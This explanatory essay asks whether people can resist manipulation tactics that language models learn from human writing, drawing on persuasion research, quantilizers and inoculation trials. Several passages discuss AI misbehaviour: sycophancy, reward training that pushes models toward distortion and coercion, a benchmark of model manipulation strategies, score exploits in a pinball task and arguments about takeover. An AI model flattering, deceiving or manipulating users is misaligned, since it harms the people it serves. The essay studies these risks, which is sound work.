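# Can people still recognise and resist manipulation that AI learned from humans, as AI grows more capable?

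## What does it mean for a manipulation tactic to be inherited, recognised and resisted?

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from an enormous quantity of human writing. That writing includes sales scripts, campaign speeches and fraudulent emails, so it contains many examples of people flattering, frightening and cheating one another. Hundreds of millions of people now deal with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and that content can change what they believe, buy or do.

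An *inherited tactic* is a way of manipulating people that a model learned from human examples. A *novel tactic* is one that emerged from training or search and appears nowhere in the human record. One reason to fear inherited tactics less is that people have had centuries to get used to flattery and fraud. But a capable model might do more with an inherited tactic than any person could, or might find a novel one.

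### How human tactics get into a language model

Developers begin with *imitation learning*, which means training a system to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. In this stage, called pre-training, the model works through a vast body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the human writer used, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total penalty.

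The total is lowest when the predictions match what people actually write. Being honest or original does not in itself lower it. If the text is a swindler's letter, the best prediction of the next line is whatever a swindler would write. Models fresh from pre-training "reproduce training data patterns indiscriminately", according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and they continue a text rather than follow an instruction. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in its essay *The persona selection model* that to predict dialogue well, a model has to simulate the people in it, real and fictional. Some of those people are con artists. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that the text contains both instruction in persuasion and examples of it, more than any one person could read.

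The next stage, post-training, usually starts with more imitation, this time of example answers to users' requests. *Reward training*, also called reinforcement learning, follows. In its best-known form, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

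The score doesn't depend on where a tactic came from, so reward training can make an inherited tactic more common without changing it. Flattery is the clearest case. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and the result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Reward training could also produce tactics that people have never used. Jones and Bergen compare it with the training of programs that play Go better than their makers, and suggest that a model rewarded for persuading could learn to do so in ways its operators cannot follow.

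Evidence on which of these happens more is still thin. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for outcomes alone pushes it towards effective but illegitimate shortcuts, though the shortcuts the study counts, distortion and coercion, are both very old. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of imitation and preference training separately in an experiment with 835 Americans. They first trained a small model on conspiracy websites to make it compliant. Further training on examples of persuasive argument increased how much its texts changed attitudes (a standardised difference of 0.30, conventionally a small effect), while a final round of preference training added almost nothing (0.03).

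That is only weak evidence that AI persuasion comes mostly from imitating humans. The preference training only ranked arguments already in the data, so it didn't let the model search for better ones. And in the same experiment, texts by GPT-4 moved people no more than neutral text did, whereas the International AI Safety Report cites a study of 25,982 people in which AI-written messages shifted views on policy by about nine percentage points.

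Anthropic believes post-training refines one human-like character without changing its basic nature. If so, what chatbots do to people should continue to resemble what people do to each other. But Anthropic is unsure whether this view will hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive, and it says the scale of post-training already increased substantially during 2025.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

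The most commonly used definitions in this field come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind. The paper defines *persuasion* as influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. This distinguishes it from coercion, which uses threats or other incentives too strong to refuse. In practice, the field uses "persuasion" to mean any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them.

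Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues define a model's output as manipulative when it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process. *Deception* is manipulation that instils a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, a daughter may make her father feel guilty for going on holiday without saying anything untrue.

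The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is clear in theory but "hard to sustain" in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound research on the benefits of exercise but also shames the client about his body. Jones and Bergen point to the selective use of facts, where every statement is true but the overall picture is misleading. Another hard case is a surgeon who mentions the 90% survival rate, knowing that "10% fatality rate" would put more patients off.

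Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is either. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts the main theories into three families, which explain manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential version of the bypassing view defines manipulation as hidden influence. Work on AI often leans towards this view. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most dangerous manipulation as the kind that shapes people's judgment without their fully realising it.

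A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden would exclude nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss but which most people would still call manipulation. It would also make recognition a complete defence by definition, because noticing manipulation would end it. In practice, people sometimes give in to a guilt trip they have recognised, so a broader definition that includes open tactics is more useful for asking what protects people.

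### Some familiar tactics and a telephone call

Six tactics are enough to start with. The right-hand column lists defences that parents, banks and consumer advisers commonly recommend, though common advice is not necessarily effective.

| Tactic | How it works | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praise makes the target like the speaker and drop their guard | Ask what the speaker wants, and judge the request as if a stranger had made it |
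| False urgency | An invented deadline leaves no time to think or ask | Stop and wait; be most suspicious when waiting seems forbidden |
| Borrowed authority | The speaker claims the standing of a bank, a doctor or the police | Check the claim through a channel the speaker did not supply |
| Social pressure | The speaker says that everyone else agrees, or that friends will disapprove | Ask who exactly, and speak to one of them |
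| Guilt | Refusing comes to feel like hurting someone | Separate the feeling from the request, and refuse without giving reasons |
| Small requests that grow | A trivial favour leads to a larger one, and that to a larger one still | Judge each request as though it were the first |

Several of these tactics already appear in research on AI. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery, false authority, social pressure and appeals to negative emotion among the features that could make a model persuasive. They note that an AI system cannot literally apply peer pressure, because it is not the user's peer, but it can still tell the user what most people would do or think. *CogManip* (2026) is a benchmark that tests models such as GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 for fifteen manipulation strategies. One is "Authority Faking", in which the model invokes outside endorsement to make its position seem beyond challenge.

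Real manipulation usually combines several of the tactics in the table. Suppose a retired teacher gets a phone call from a man who says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that someone is emptying her account and that she must move her savings within the next few minutes to a "safe account", which is actually his own. He asks her to confirm her postcode, then to open her banking app, and then to make the transfer. The caller claims the bank's authority, invents a deadline, frightens her, and starts with a request so small that refusing would seem rude.

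### Knowing, noticing, resisting and being protected

Whether the teacher keeps her savings depends on several things that people tend to run together under the heading of "awareness".

She may recognise the scam in principle, meaning that she knows such calls exist and would identify this one at once if someone described it to her over breakfast. This is part of what advertising researchers call *persuasion knowledge*, which is what people know about persuaders' motives and methods and use to cope with them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) introduced the term and criticised theories of persuasion for ignoring this knowledge. Training can add to it. One method, *inoculation*, exposes people to a weakened example of a technique, with a warning and a rebuttal, so that they resist it later.

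Knowing about the scam beforehand does not guarantee that the teacher will notice it during the call. *Recognition*, used without qualification, means noticing a known tactic while someone is using it on you. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed that shoppers draw on what they know about salespeople only when they infer that the salesperson may be trying to persuade them. Whether they infer this depends on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. In the bank call, the story of a thief in the account gives the teacher a different motive to think about and the deadline uses up her attention, so the tactics she needs to recognise also make recognition harder.

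*Resistance* means not being moved by a tactic, whether or not you recognised it. The teacher may suspect a fraud and still send the money, because she fears losing everything more than looking foolish. Or she may suspect nothing and refuse, because she never does banking by telephone or because the man's manner irritates her. El-Sayed and colleagues, following the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, distinguish manipulation that bypasses reason from manipulation that counters it. The first kind works outside awareness, so the target has little to recognise. The second stirs up feelings that the target is aware of but may still obey, so recognition does not guarantee resistance.

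For the same reason, counting the tactics in a transcript is a poor way to measure the harm they did. Researchers sometimes count *manipulative cues*, which are features of a message that they treat as signs of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or behaviour.

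Finally, the teacher may have a rule that whenever anyone rings about money, she hangs up and calls the bank herself on the number on the back of her card. This is a *procedural defence*, a rule or check that protects people even if they don't recognise the tactic. She can believe everything the caller says and still be safe, provided that she follows the rule and her call really reaches the bank. Her persuasion knowledge matters only if it led her to adopt the rule. During the call, she needs the habit of following it, because a skilled caller will try to talk her out of it.

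### What AI could do with the call

AI could change the bank call in five ways, and they put different strains on these protections.

A model could **copy** the call. If it has learned from fraudsters' scripts, and from the warnings that quote them, it can produce the same script in fluent English or Polish. The tactic keeps its place in the table, and whatever protected the teacher from a human caller must now counter the same tactic from a model.

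It could **combine** the call with other tactics. The voice thanks her for being so careful, mentions that her neighbours have already secured their accounts, and sounds hurt when she hesitates. The combination may be unfamiliar even though each part is familiar, and El-Sayed and colleagues still hope to learn how such mechanisms build on one another. A model can also change the combination in response to what she says, as a skilled human caller does, and it can spread the parts over weeks of friendly messages in steps too small to notice.

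**Personalisation** means fitting a message to facts about its recipient. In the call, the model could mention the branch where the teacher opened her account, or choose fear over flattery because her earlier messages suggest that she worries. El-Sayed and colleagues regard personalisation as fairly harmless by itself, since a good argument should also suit its audience, but they note that fearmongering may sway an anxious person more easily. Jones and Bergen add that a chatbot doesn't need the facts beforehand because it can ask for them in conversation.

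**Scaling** the call means making it far more often and more cheaply. Suppose one person in a thousand sends the money. Ten human callers who each make fifty calls a day will find a victim every other day. Software that makes a million calls a day with the same script and success rate will find a thousand victims a day, even though people have become no worse at recognising the scam.

The last possibility is that AI could **replace** the call with something new. By definition, the human record has no tested example of this, but a model might learn from millions of scored conversations that asking harmless questions in a certain order makes people agree to a transfer, without the victims or the model's owners being able to say why. Nothing in the teacher's persuasion knowledge would match this tactic. Her rule about calling the bank might still protect her, unless the questions also led her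 to skip it.

The line between a new manipulation tactic and a combination of old ones is blurry, because a combination can work in a way that none of its parts does alone. A workable test is whether a person who read the whole transcript afterwards could name the tactics that made it effective. If she could, the manipulation is a combination of old tactics, and the remaining question is whether she could have recognised them in time to resist.

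## Why might tactics copied from people be the safer kind?

If AI manipulation turns out to be old tactics in new mixtures, there is an argument for being somewhat relieved. It has four steps:

1. Language models copy what people do, so the manipulation they produce is human manipulation.
2. People have met human manipulation before.
3. Meeting it has given them defences, some in their own heads and some in institutions such as banks and courts.
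4. A tactic that people already have defences against is easier to counter than one that nobody has seen.

The conclusion is only that tactics copied from people would do less harm than novel ones. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect the copied tactics to do a great deal of harm.

### How far an imitator shares human limits

The most developed argument that copying people makes AI safer is about human extinction, a much larger danger than fraud. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider it very unlikely that a highly advanced system that learns only by imitating humans would cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be such a poor imitation of a person that anyone could tell the difference. Training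 makes an imitator harder to distinguish from humans, so better training should make this outcome less likely.

An earlier mathematical result suggests the same. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask a human demonstrator what to do. If an event would be unlikely with the human acting the whole time, there is a limit on how likely it becomes when the imitator acts instead. The imitator also asks for help less and less often.

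Cohen and Hutter's argument is about extinction. Extending it to manipulation is an inference, and makes it much weaker. Nobody has ever wiped out humanity, but people flatter, frighten and defraud one another every day, and an AI that perfectly imitates a swindler will defraud people too. The argument still suggests a limit on skill and invention. If nobody can tell the AI from a person, it shouldn't be using tactics that no person would use, or lying better than the best human liars.

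That limit applies only within a single conversation. Software that makes a million fraudulent calls a day could sound like an ordinary human fraudster on every call. No human has had that reach, so human behaviour is a poor guide to what an imitator would do with it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, warns that systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous.

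Today's chatbots may not be imitators, either. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation with reinforcement learning, which they consider far more dangerous because it makes systems "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Chatbots are trained with both. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes current leading models as reinforcement learners with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model, and shows that the penalty can fail to do this. So "models copy what people do" describes the start of training better than the finished model. How far reward training moves a model away from its human examples is a separate question.

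### What people learn from being persuaded

The idea that exposure builds defences has a long history in consumer research. In Friestad and Wright's model, people build up persuasion knowledge over a lifetime, including beliefs about how marketers' tactics affect the mind and whether those tactics are fair. People also learn by trying to persuade others. A shopper who bargains with a car dealer, for example, may later ask her landlord for a lower rent.

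This knowledge works by changing what a tactic means. A customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until they realise that the assistant compliments everybody who picks up an expensive coat, and then the same words become a reason to be careful.

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics. This fairly directly supports the idea that people recognise old tactics more easily than new ones, since nobody can be literate in a tactic that nobody has used. But this literacy is about marketers, and someone who can easily tell what a car dealer is trying to do may have no idea what a chatbot, or the company behind it, is trying to get her to do.

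A tactic that people have long known about may also be new to the person it is used on. Swindlers have been promising marriage for centuries, but a widower who joins his first dating site at seventy may never have dealt with one. He benefits from other people's experience only if somebody has passed it on to him.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a more general case for optimism in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are not gullible. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listeners did better by ignoring everyone, and communication would collapse. Since humans rely on communication, Mercier concludes that they must have evolved ways of sorting good information from bad, which he calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and means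 well.

He cites the poor record of mass persuasion, arguing that advertising, election campaigns and even totalitarian propaganda changed far fewer minds than people suppose, and worked best on audiences already inclined to believe the message. He thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

Mercier's view, if right, is reassuring about AI, but it does little to show that tactics copied from people are safer than new ones, because open vigilance doesn't depend on knowing the tactic. A person who refuses to send money to strangers because their story sounds implausible would also be protected from an unfamiliar approach, as long as it too relied on a story she found implausible.

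Much of Mercier's evidence also comes from cases where millions of people received the same message, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections as they come up. The International AI Safety Report cites a shift of about nine percentage points in policy views, which is large by the standards of political campaigning. Mercier could fairly reply that when people change their minds because of a good argument, their vigilance is working as it should. That reply is less reassuring if the claims in the argument are false or carefully selected and the listener can't check them.

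In *How to Outsmart an AI*, an article in *Skeptic* magazine, Zeller (2026) thinks that the familiar tools of sceptical thinking "may help" people recognise and resist manipulation by AI chatbots, because the manipulation techniques are old. His example is a fortune teller who arrives in a village, reads the shop signs, listens to gossip in the market, and then astonishes a stranger with facts about his own life. Sceptics call this hot reading, and scammers now get the same kind of information from social media. Human con artists also change their approach when an argument fails, and Zeller says AI adds the potential to automate this.

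The fortune teller example also shows that knowing the trick may not help much. A villager who had heard of hot reading could still be astonished if he didn't know that this woman had spent the morning in the market. Zeller himself writes that people are often easier to manipulate than they like to think, which is hard to reconcile with Mercier's view.

The argument has firmer support from institutions, which can make rules against tactics they already know. A legislature can ban fake countdown clocks on shopping websites because it knows what they are, and a bank can delay a large first payment to a new account because it has seen how "safe account" frauds work. Neither can write a rule aimed at a tactic that nobody has described, although a broad rule, such as the payment delay, may happen to catch one. Teaching has a similar limit because inoculation needs a technique to demonstrate, and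 even then trials have to test whether it works.

### Why old frauds still succeed

A familiar tactic can still work very well. In the nineteenth century, swindlers sent letters about a rich man in a Spanish prison who would share his fortune with anyone who helped to pay for his release. American newspapers were warning readers about this fraud by the 1890s. A century later, people were still paying advance fees in response to emails with much the same plot, now about a dead banker or an exiled official. Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including nearly $3 billion to impostors, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Some of those impostors may have used AI, but pretending to be someone trustworthy is one of the oldest kinds of fraud.

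One reason to doubt that tactics copied from people are weaker is that fraudsters have already filtered them. Swindlers dropped many of the tactics that failed and reused the ones that brought in money, so the scripts that survive in human writing are skewed towards what worked. A model that learns from those scripts therefore starts with tactics that have succeeded on people, whereas a novel tactic is untested and could easily be useless.

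Defences can also make people reject honest requests. Someone who hung up on every urgent caller would sometimes hang up on the hospital. Banks do ring customers about fraud, and friends do sometimes need money in a hurry, so people can't treat every sign of manipulation as proof of it.

A fraudster with cheap software can make up for better defences by trying more people. Even if public warnings halved a scam's success rate, which would be a good result, he could cancel the gain by doubling the number of calls.

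### A ceiling on novelty

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised the idea that staying close to human behaviour limits the damage a system can do. She proposed a design called the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes as a compromise between a human and a system that always chooses the highest-scoring action.

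A quantilizer begins with the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks at random from those, using the human weights. If *q* is 1, it imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action a human might conceivably take.

Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that a human takes action *a*. The quantilizer throws away everything except a fraction *q* of the total probability, then divides what is left by *q* so that it adds up to 1 again. Each action it keeps therefore has a probability of *D*(*a*)/*q*, or less for an action on the borderline, and each action it discards has a probability of zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the result as

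*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

where *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes the action. Adding this up over several actions gives the same rule for any event: the quantilizer makes it at most 1/*q* times likelier.

Suppose people have written 100,000 sales messages, and 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, use a particular tactic. A quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent keeps the 1,000 messages that sell best. If the tactic works so well that all 100 messages are kept, it will appear in 1 in 10 of the kept messages, which is the highest share it can reach. If the tactic makes no difference to sales, it should stay at about 1 in 1,000.

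| How often people use the tactic | Ceiling when *q* is 10 percent | Ceiling when *q* is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never |
| 1 message in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 message in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 message in 100 | 1 in 10 | Every message |
| 1 message in 20 | 1 in 2 | Every message |

So the ceiling limits new tactics much more than common ones. A quantilizer won't use a tactic that people never use, but it could use one as common as flattery in every message it sends. A quantilizer working in sales might be much pushier than the average salesperson without ever surprising anyone.

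Carey's analysis also gives a reason to fear new tactics in particular. He divides an action's value into a score the designer wrote down, such as sales, and a hidden part covering everything else the designer cares about. Suppose the hidden part can only make things worse, and human behaviour does at most *k* hidden harm on average. A quantilizer then does at most *k*/*q* on average. If ordinary sales messages do customers an average of two cents' worth of harm each, messages from the top 1 percent by sales (*q* = 0.01) do at most two dollars' worth on average.

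No such limit exists for a system that sometimes does things humans never do. Human examples contain no information about how harmful those actions are, so the worst case could be arbitrarily bad. This result comes closest to proving that unknown tactics are more dangerous, but it covers only the worst case. It doesn't show that a typical new tactic would do more harm than a typical old one.

The guarantee has some large gaps. As MIRI says, much depends on which human behaviour the system starts from. If the examples come from a fraudulent call centre, the guarantee allows fraud from the start. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which matters here because a conversation is a series of moves.

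The ceiling can be much higher for a sequence of messages if a system quantilizes each message separately. Suppose a fraud needs three unusual messages in a row, and a human would send each one 1 time in 1,000, independently of the others. A human would produce the whole sequence once in a billion conversations. A system that quantilizes each message at 1 percent could send each one 1 time in 10, and so produce the sequence once in a thousand conversations. At a million conversations a day, humans would produce it about once every three years, while the system could produce it a thousand times a day. Each message would be within the human range, but hardly anyone would have met the sequence before.

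Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks where the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximised the score exploited flaws like this in all three tasks. Quantilizers did better than these systems on the designer's real goal in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. Staying close to human behaviour kept the systems away from strange exploits, although three small control problems are very different from conversation. Carey says in his essay *When to use quantilization* that it is still unclear whether the method's assumptions fit realistic and important tasks.

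### Predicting people can take more than human ability

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. He therefore disputes the assumption behind the comforting view of imitation, that a system that learns from human text will end up with roughly human abilities.

One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The page's author only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first must factorise it to predict the primes, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for very large numbers. He also points out that people make mistakes without trying, whereas a predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person will make. He compares such a predictor to an actress who knows a man less capable than herself well enough to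 play him perfectly, errors included.

Yudkowsky did not think GPT-4 had reached this level, and described it as still less smart than a human in many ways. Some readers objected that a harder training task doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Their objection is weakest against the claim that training to predict text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

The text that models learn from includes people's replies, which is worrying for manipulation. Models learn from arguments, negotiations and exchanges with fraudsters, and predicting the next reply means learning what makes people agree, hesitate or walk away. Because a model is trained on far more of these exchanges than any swindler could read, it might learn more about what influences people than any human has, even if the letters it writes when imitating a swindler are no better than a swindler's. Rewarding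 the model for results could then lead it to use that extra knowledge.

Cohen and Hutter answer two related arguments by Yudkowsky, though not this essay. In 2008, he argued that very good prediction requires some part of the system to choose what to pay attention to in pursuit of accuracy, and that this part might seize control of the world to get more accurate predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to think its choices affected the world. It has only ever observed their effect on a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, and the simplest explanation of its experience is that it can't affect anything else.

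The other argument comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in January 2023 that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from goals to plans must contain that ability somewhere. Cohen and Hutter interpret the danger as a planning process inside the system that decides to take control of people. They reply that imitating humans requires only human planning, which is good but a bit lazy, and that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, part of a model could work out which emails would get a factory built without the emails being sent.

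These are reasonable answers to the fear that an imitator will develop aims of its own. But they don't establish how much a predictor might learn about persuasion. They also don't rule out misuse, since a fraudster has his own aims and can send the emails the model writes.

One reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's essay in 2024 thought the question of what a pure text predictor could do no longer mattered in practice, because developers now add synthetic data and reward training. Those additions weaken both the essay as an account of current chatbots and Cohen and Hutter's reassurance.

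## Does teaching people the techniques protect them?

If knowing old tactics helps people resist them, then teaching the tactics should protect people who don't know them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, mostly under the name "inoculation". Most of their trials concern misleading articles and social media posts, and the few trials with chatbots are recent.

### From tooth-brushing to fake news

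The American psychologist William McGuire began with beliefs that his students had never heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He reasoned that these beliefs would be easy to overturn because the students had never had to defend them, just as a new virus spreads fast among people who have never been exposed to one like it. In experiments published from 1961, he and his colleagues gave some students arguments for a belief, and gave others weak arguments against it together with replies. When the students later faced a stronger attack on the belief, those who had read the weak arguments and replies held on to it better than those who had read only supporting arguments.

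Inoculation now usually follows these steps:

1. A warning that someone may try to mislead you, which gives you a reason to prepare.
2. A weakened example of the attack, too feeble or silly to persuade you.
3. A rebuttal that explains what is wrong with it.
4. In some versions, practice, in which you write your own rebuttals or try out the technique yourself.

In the classical theory, the warning makes people want to defend themselves and the example shows them what to expect. Both make people more willing and able to counterargue, aloud or in their heads.

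McGuire thought inoculation worked only for beliefs that nobody had challenged before, according to an article from 1619 Education. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, disagreed and argued that it could also help people who had already seen the misinformation. If McGuire had been right, inoculation would be of little use to adults who have heard sales talk all their lives.

A lesson can protect people against more than the examples it covers. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes inoculation as a model for teaching people about AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which people also resisted arguments their lesson had not mentioned. But resisting new arguments against one belief is different from resisting new kinds of manipulation, so a lesson about guilt trips may not help against flattery.

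Nobody can prepare people for every falsehood, so researchers turned to teaching the techniques that many falsehoods share. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free browser game in which players build a following by spreading fake news. The game rewards them for using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) compared it with an unrelated game in a trial with 196 people. Those who played *Bad News* became better and more confident at spotting the techniques in 18 fake headlines.

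### What ninety seconds of video can do

Videos reach more people than games do. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five videos they had made, each about 90 seconds long. Each video warned viewers about one manipulation technique, explained it, and showed a harmless comic example. In six randomised trials with 6,464 people, participants watched either one of the five videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts. Some posts used the technique, and others covered similar topics without it.

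The table shows the results of the first five trials as standardised differences, which are the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A difference of 0.5 means that the average person who saw the inoculation video did better than about 69 percent of the people who saw the neutral one, compared with 58 percent for a difference of 0.2.

| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
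|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos improved recognition much more than they changed what people trusted or said they would share. The average gain across the five videos was 0.50 for recognition, 0.21 for trust and 0.17 for sharing. The scapegoating video made people more confident (0.35) without clearly improving their judgement of what to trust, which could do harm if confident people check less.

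The trials also made recognition easier than it is in everyday life, because asking participants whether a post is manipulative tells them what to look for. In the sixth trial, some participants answered the question about sharing first, and the benefit remained. But after one or two posts, they would have known which questions were coming.

For a more realistic test, the team ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched them. Within a day, the team showed a random 30 percent of the viewers one headline and asked which technique, if any, it used. The 11,432 people who answered were right slightly more often than 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video. The effect size was 0.09, just under the 0.10 that the team had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. That is a gain of at most four or five percentage points.

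Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, question whether people who can identify a technique when asked will also notice it unprompted while scrolling. They found that inoculation had a limited effect in that setting. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got better results with 2,430 people in Britain, who used a simulated social media platform containing real examples of misinformation. Inoculated people engaged with those posts less, and inoculation worked better than tagging the posts as false. Measuring engagement comes closer to measuring resistance than asking people to identify techniques does, although ignoring a post takes much less effort than refusing someone who keeps talking to you.

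### How quickly the lesson fades

Lessons about manipulation help little if people forget them before they need them. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants, which followed people for about a month. The experiments tested a written message about the scientific consensus on climate change, the *Bad News* game, and a video about emotional language. Some participants also had a booster session after eight or nine days.

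| Lesson | Straight afterwards | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video | 0.30 | Not in this trial | 0.23 | 0.44 (memory booster) |

These are again standardised differences from a control group, but each lesson had its own test, so the rows are not directly comparable. In the written trial, people estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84 to 80 percent among people without the lesson. Among those who had just read the lesson, the average rose from 85 to 92 percent despite the petition. The test therefore measured resistance directly, and some of the effect lasted a month, which is encouraging. But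 that lesson prepared people for one falsehood. Lessons about techniques are broader, which Maertens and colleagues suggest may make them harder to remember or apply.

The evidence on how long the effects of videos last is somewhat inconsistent. The largest video trial still found an effect after 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues say in their discussion that the effects of games and videos were no longer statistically significant within two weeks. Many participants also dropped out, up to 60 percent in one experiment, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

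The boosters worked mainly by helping people remember. A second video that repeated how to spot emotional language kept the effect at full strength, while one that only reminded viewers of the danger did not reliably improve memory or motivation. Public campaigns that mainly tell people to be afraid of scams may therefore help less than campaigns that teach people how to spot them.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

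Suppose a woman sees 100 posts, of which 10 are false. Before a lesson, she rejects 6 of the false posts and 18 of the 90 true ones. Afterwards, she rejects 8 false posts and 36 true ones. She now catches two more false posts but also rejects 18 more true ones. A trial that counted only the false posts would show only that her success rate had risen from 60 to 80 percent.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say "false". One common measure of the ability is

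*d*′ = *z*(share of false posts rejected) − *z*(share of true posts rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The woman scored 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 before the lesson. Afterwards she scored 0.84 − (−0.25), which is also 1.09. She had become more suspicious without becoming any better at telling true from false.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) found much the same effect in people who played *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. The paper reanalysed five earlier studies with a related method that makes fewer assumptions about the bell curves. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling the two apart.

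Other experiments support them. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report four attempts by student teams to repeat the 2020 trial with more true posts. In all four, the game lowered belief in both false and true posts by the same or nearly the same amount.

One Indian study with 1,002 participants had seemed to be an exception, with a gain in discrimination of 0.45. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order for about half of them. The gain fell to 0.04, which was not significant, and suspicion did not clearly rise either. Their sample was large enough to detect a gain of 0.30 but could easily have missed one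 of 0.10.

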